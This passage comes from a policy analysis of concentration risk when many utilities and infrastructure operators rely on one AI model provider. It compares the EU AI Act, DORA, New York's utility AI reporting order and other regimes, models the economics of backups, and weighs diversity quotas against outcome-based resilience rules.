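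The Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses, which include AI that serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The duties cover risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). Even after the duties start, an agent that only sorts alarms or drafts switching plans may not count as a safety component.

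*The AI Resilience Gap* says that laws like the AI Act address whether a system is trustworthy, while resilience rules address whether the service can continue without it. The contrast is useful but slightly overstated, because the Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand faults and mentions backups as a way to do so. However, it does not require different operators to avoid depending on the same supplier.

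New York's order is more modest, but it applies to utilities. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered them to report their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the order covers gas, water and electricity. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) says utilities must describe how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI. That would help the commission tell a demand forecaster from an agent. But unless utilities also name the model and its provider, ten of them could report using a generative model to sort alarms without the commission learning that all ten use the same one.

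| Regime | What authorities can see | What they can require | AI model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Which suppliers financial firms have contracts with | Information and inspections, plus recommendations without fines | No specialist AI developer designated yet |
| UK critical third parties | Designated suppliers' tests and incidents | Compliance with resilience rules | Designation still only anticipated in July 2026 |
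| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents, test results and serious incidents | Changes to a model, limits on its sale, fines | Covered directly |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Records of individual AI systems | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, from December 2027 | Covered mainly if they supply the finished system |
| New York order | Utilities' AI uses and the kind of model | Reports twice a year | Not covered |

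### Power and telecoms have no full equivalent

No power or telecoms regulator combines a DORA-style register of suppliers with direct oversight of the most important ones. NERC's supply-chain standard requires North American grid companies to assess the security of certain vendors, but NERC has no authority over those vendors. In June 2025 New York began work on cybersecurity rules for utilities, which Hodgson Russ' *The New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps* also describes as obligations on the regulated companies.

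The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, covers cloud providers as well as energy and telecoms companies, but it concerns the security of each company and does not give authorities a register of which companies depend on which others. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, comes closer to addressing these dependencies because it would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as energy, water and transport. But it is aimed at operators' direct suppliers, so it might not cover a provider whose AI model is built into another vendor's product.

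Telecoms regulators have intervened more forcefully, but mostly because they distrusted a supplier. In 2020 the British government ordered carriers to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. This left them largely dependent on Ericsson and Nokia, so the government also set aside £250 million to help other suppliers enter the market. A ban on Chinese AI models could similarly leave infrastructure operators dependent on fewer suppliers.

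The easiest improvement would be to add a few columns to reports like New York's for the model, its version, its provider and the cloud it runs on. The commission could then calculate the effective number of suppliers for its own utilities, which nobody can do today. Utilities would need their vendors to disclose which models their products use, so the commission might have to require that too. It would also have to protect the results, because a full list of which utilities use which model would help an attacker choose a target.

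### Why one operator will not pay for everyone's protection

Suppose all twenty companies use one provider, which has a serious outage about once every ten years. Each company's loss of its agent causes $10 million of harm, of which the company bears $2 million and its customers and neighbours bear the rest. A backup on separate infrastructure would prevent this harm and cost each company $500,000 a year.

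The backup would save society an average of $1 million a year per company, twice what it costs. But it would save the company only $200,000 a year, so a company that looks only at its own accounts won't buy it. If all twenty decide this way, together they avoid spending $10 million a year and leave the region with $20 million a year in expected harm.

The problem is worse if the harm rises steeply once many companies are affected. The first company to buy a backup then does very little to reduce the harm, because the other nineteen would still lose their agents. It might even end up lending engineers to neighbours that saved money by not buying one. A company does itself benefit from choosing a different provider from its neighbours, because they can help when its provider fails. But it can't count on this, since the neighbours may later switch to the same provider.

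Operators could share the cost of backup AI capacity in the way that many grid companies share the cost of reserve power. No grid company wants to pay for spare power stations that mainly protect others, so many belong to groups that require each member to provide a share of the reserve. A single shared AI backup, however, would be another common dependency. Regulators could encourage individual companies to buy separate backups by announcing that they will accept the cost, since many power companies can charge customers only for costs their regulator accepts as reasonable.

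European clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, have come under pressure to use more than one cloud vendor, though not through a quota (Alexander, 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*). Risk managers and regulators there see reliance on a few technology suppliers as a barrier to resilience.

### The case against requiring diversity

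A regulator could require diversity, for instance by capping the share of operators in a region that may use any one model. The most obvious objection is cost. A large grid company can afford to test two models, but a small-town water utility may have nobody to test even one. It might give up on agents, or it might sign a contract with a second provider to satisfy the regulator and never try switching to it, which *The AI Resilience Gap* would call another fictional fallback.

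A cap would also force some operators to use a weaker model. Suppose the best model gives bad advice on 2% of unusual grid faults and the next best on 4%, with a correlation of 0.26 between their errors. A storm then causes the same unusual fault at all twenty companies.

| | All twenty use the best model | Ten use each model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies that get bad advice | 0.4 | 0.6 |
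| Chance that all twenty get bad advice | 2% | 0.8% |
| Chance that at least ten get bad advice | 2% | 5.2% |

The cap makes the worst outcome less than half as likely but raises the average number of errors by half. If bad advice at ten companies is enough to cause a blackout, the cap makes blackouts more likely. To tell whether the cap does more good than harm, a regulator would need to know how many failures the region can absorb, which changes with the weather.

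Another objection is that using a second supplier adds complexity. Operators need software to switch between the two, and that software can fail. In the Microsoft outage of November 2026, automatic rerouting spread the failure to servers that had been working. Staff must also learn how both models tend to go wrong, which makes them slower to notice when one is behaving oddly.

Detailed rules would also become outdated quickly. According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write AI-specific rules because the technology changes within months. A list of approved model pairs could be obsolete before it took effect.

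These objections to quotas are strong, but they apply less to rules about results. A regulator could require each operator to be able to run safely for 24 hours without any agent, and check this with an unannounced exercise. Each operator could decide whether to use a second provider, a local model or more staff. The rule would also give operators a reason not to let agents become essential. It would be expensive for those that had already cut their staff, and it would not prevent bad advice from a model that is running normally.

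Quick warnings about bad advice would help, especially when many companies use the same model. A company that discovers its agent misreads a certain fault could warn all the others. At present it may have little reason to do so, because a report could embarrass the company or its vendor. Aviation dealt with a similar reluctance by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties. A similar scheme for control rooms would cost far less than giving every company a second model, though it would help only after someone had noticed the first mistake.
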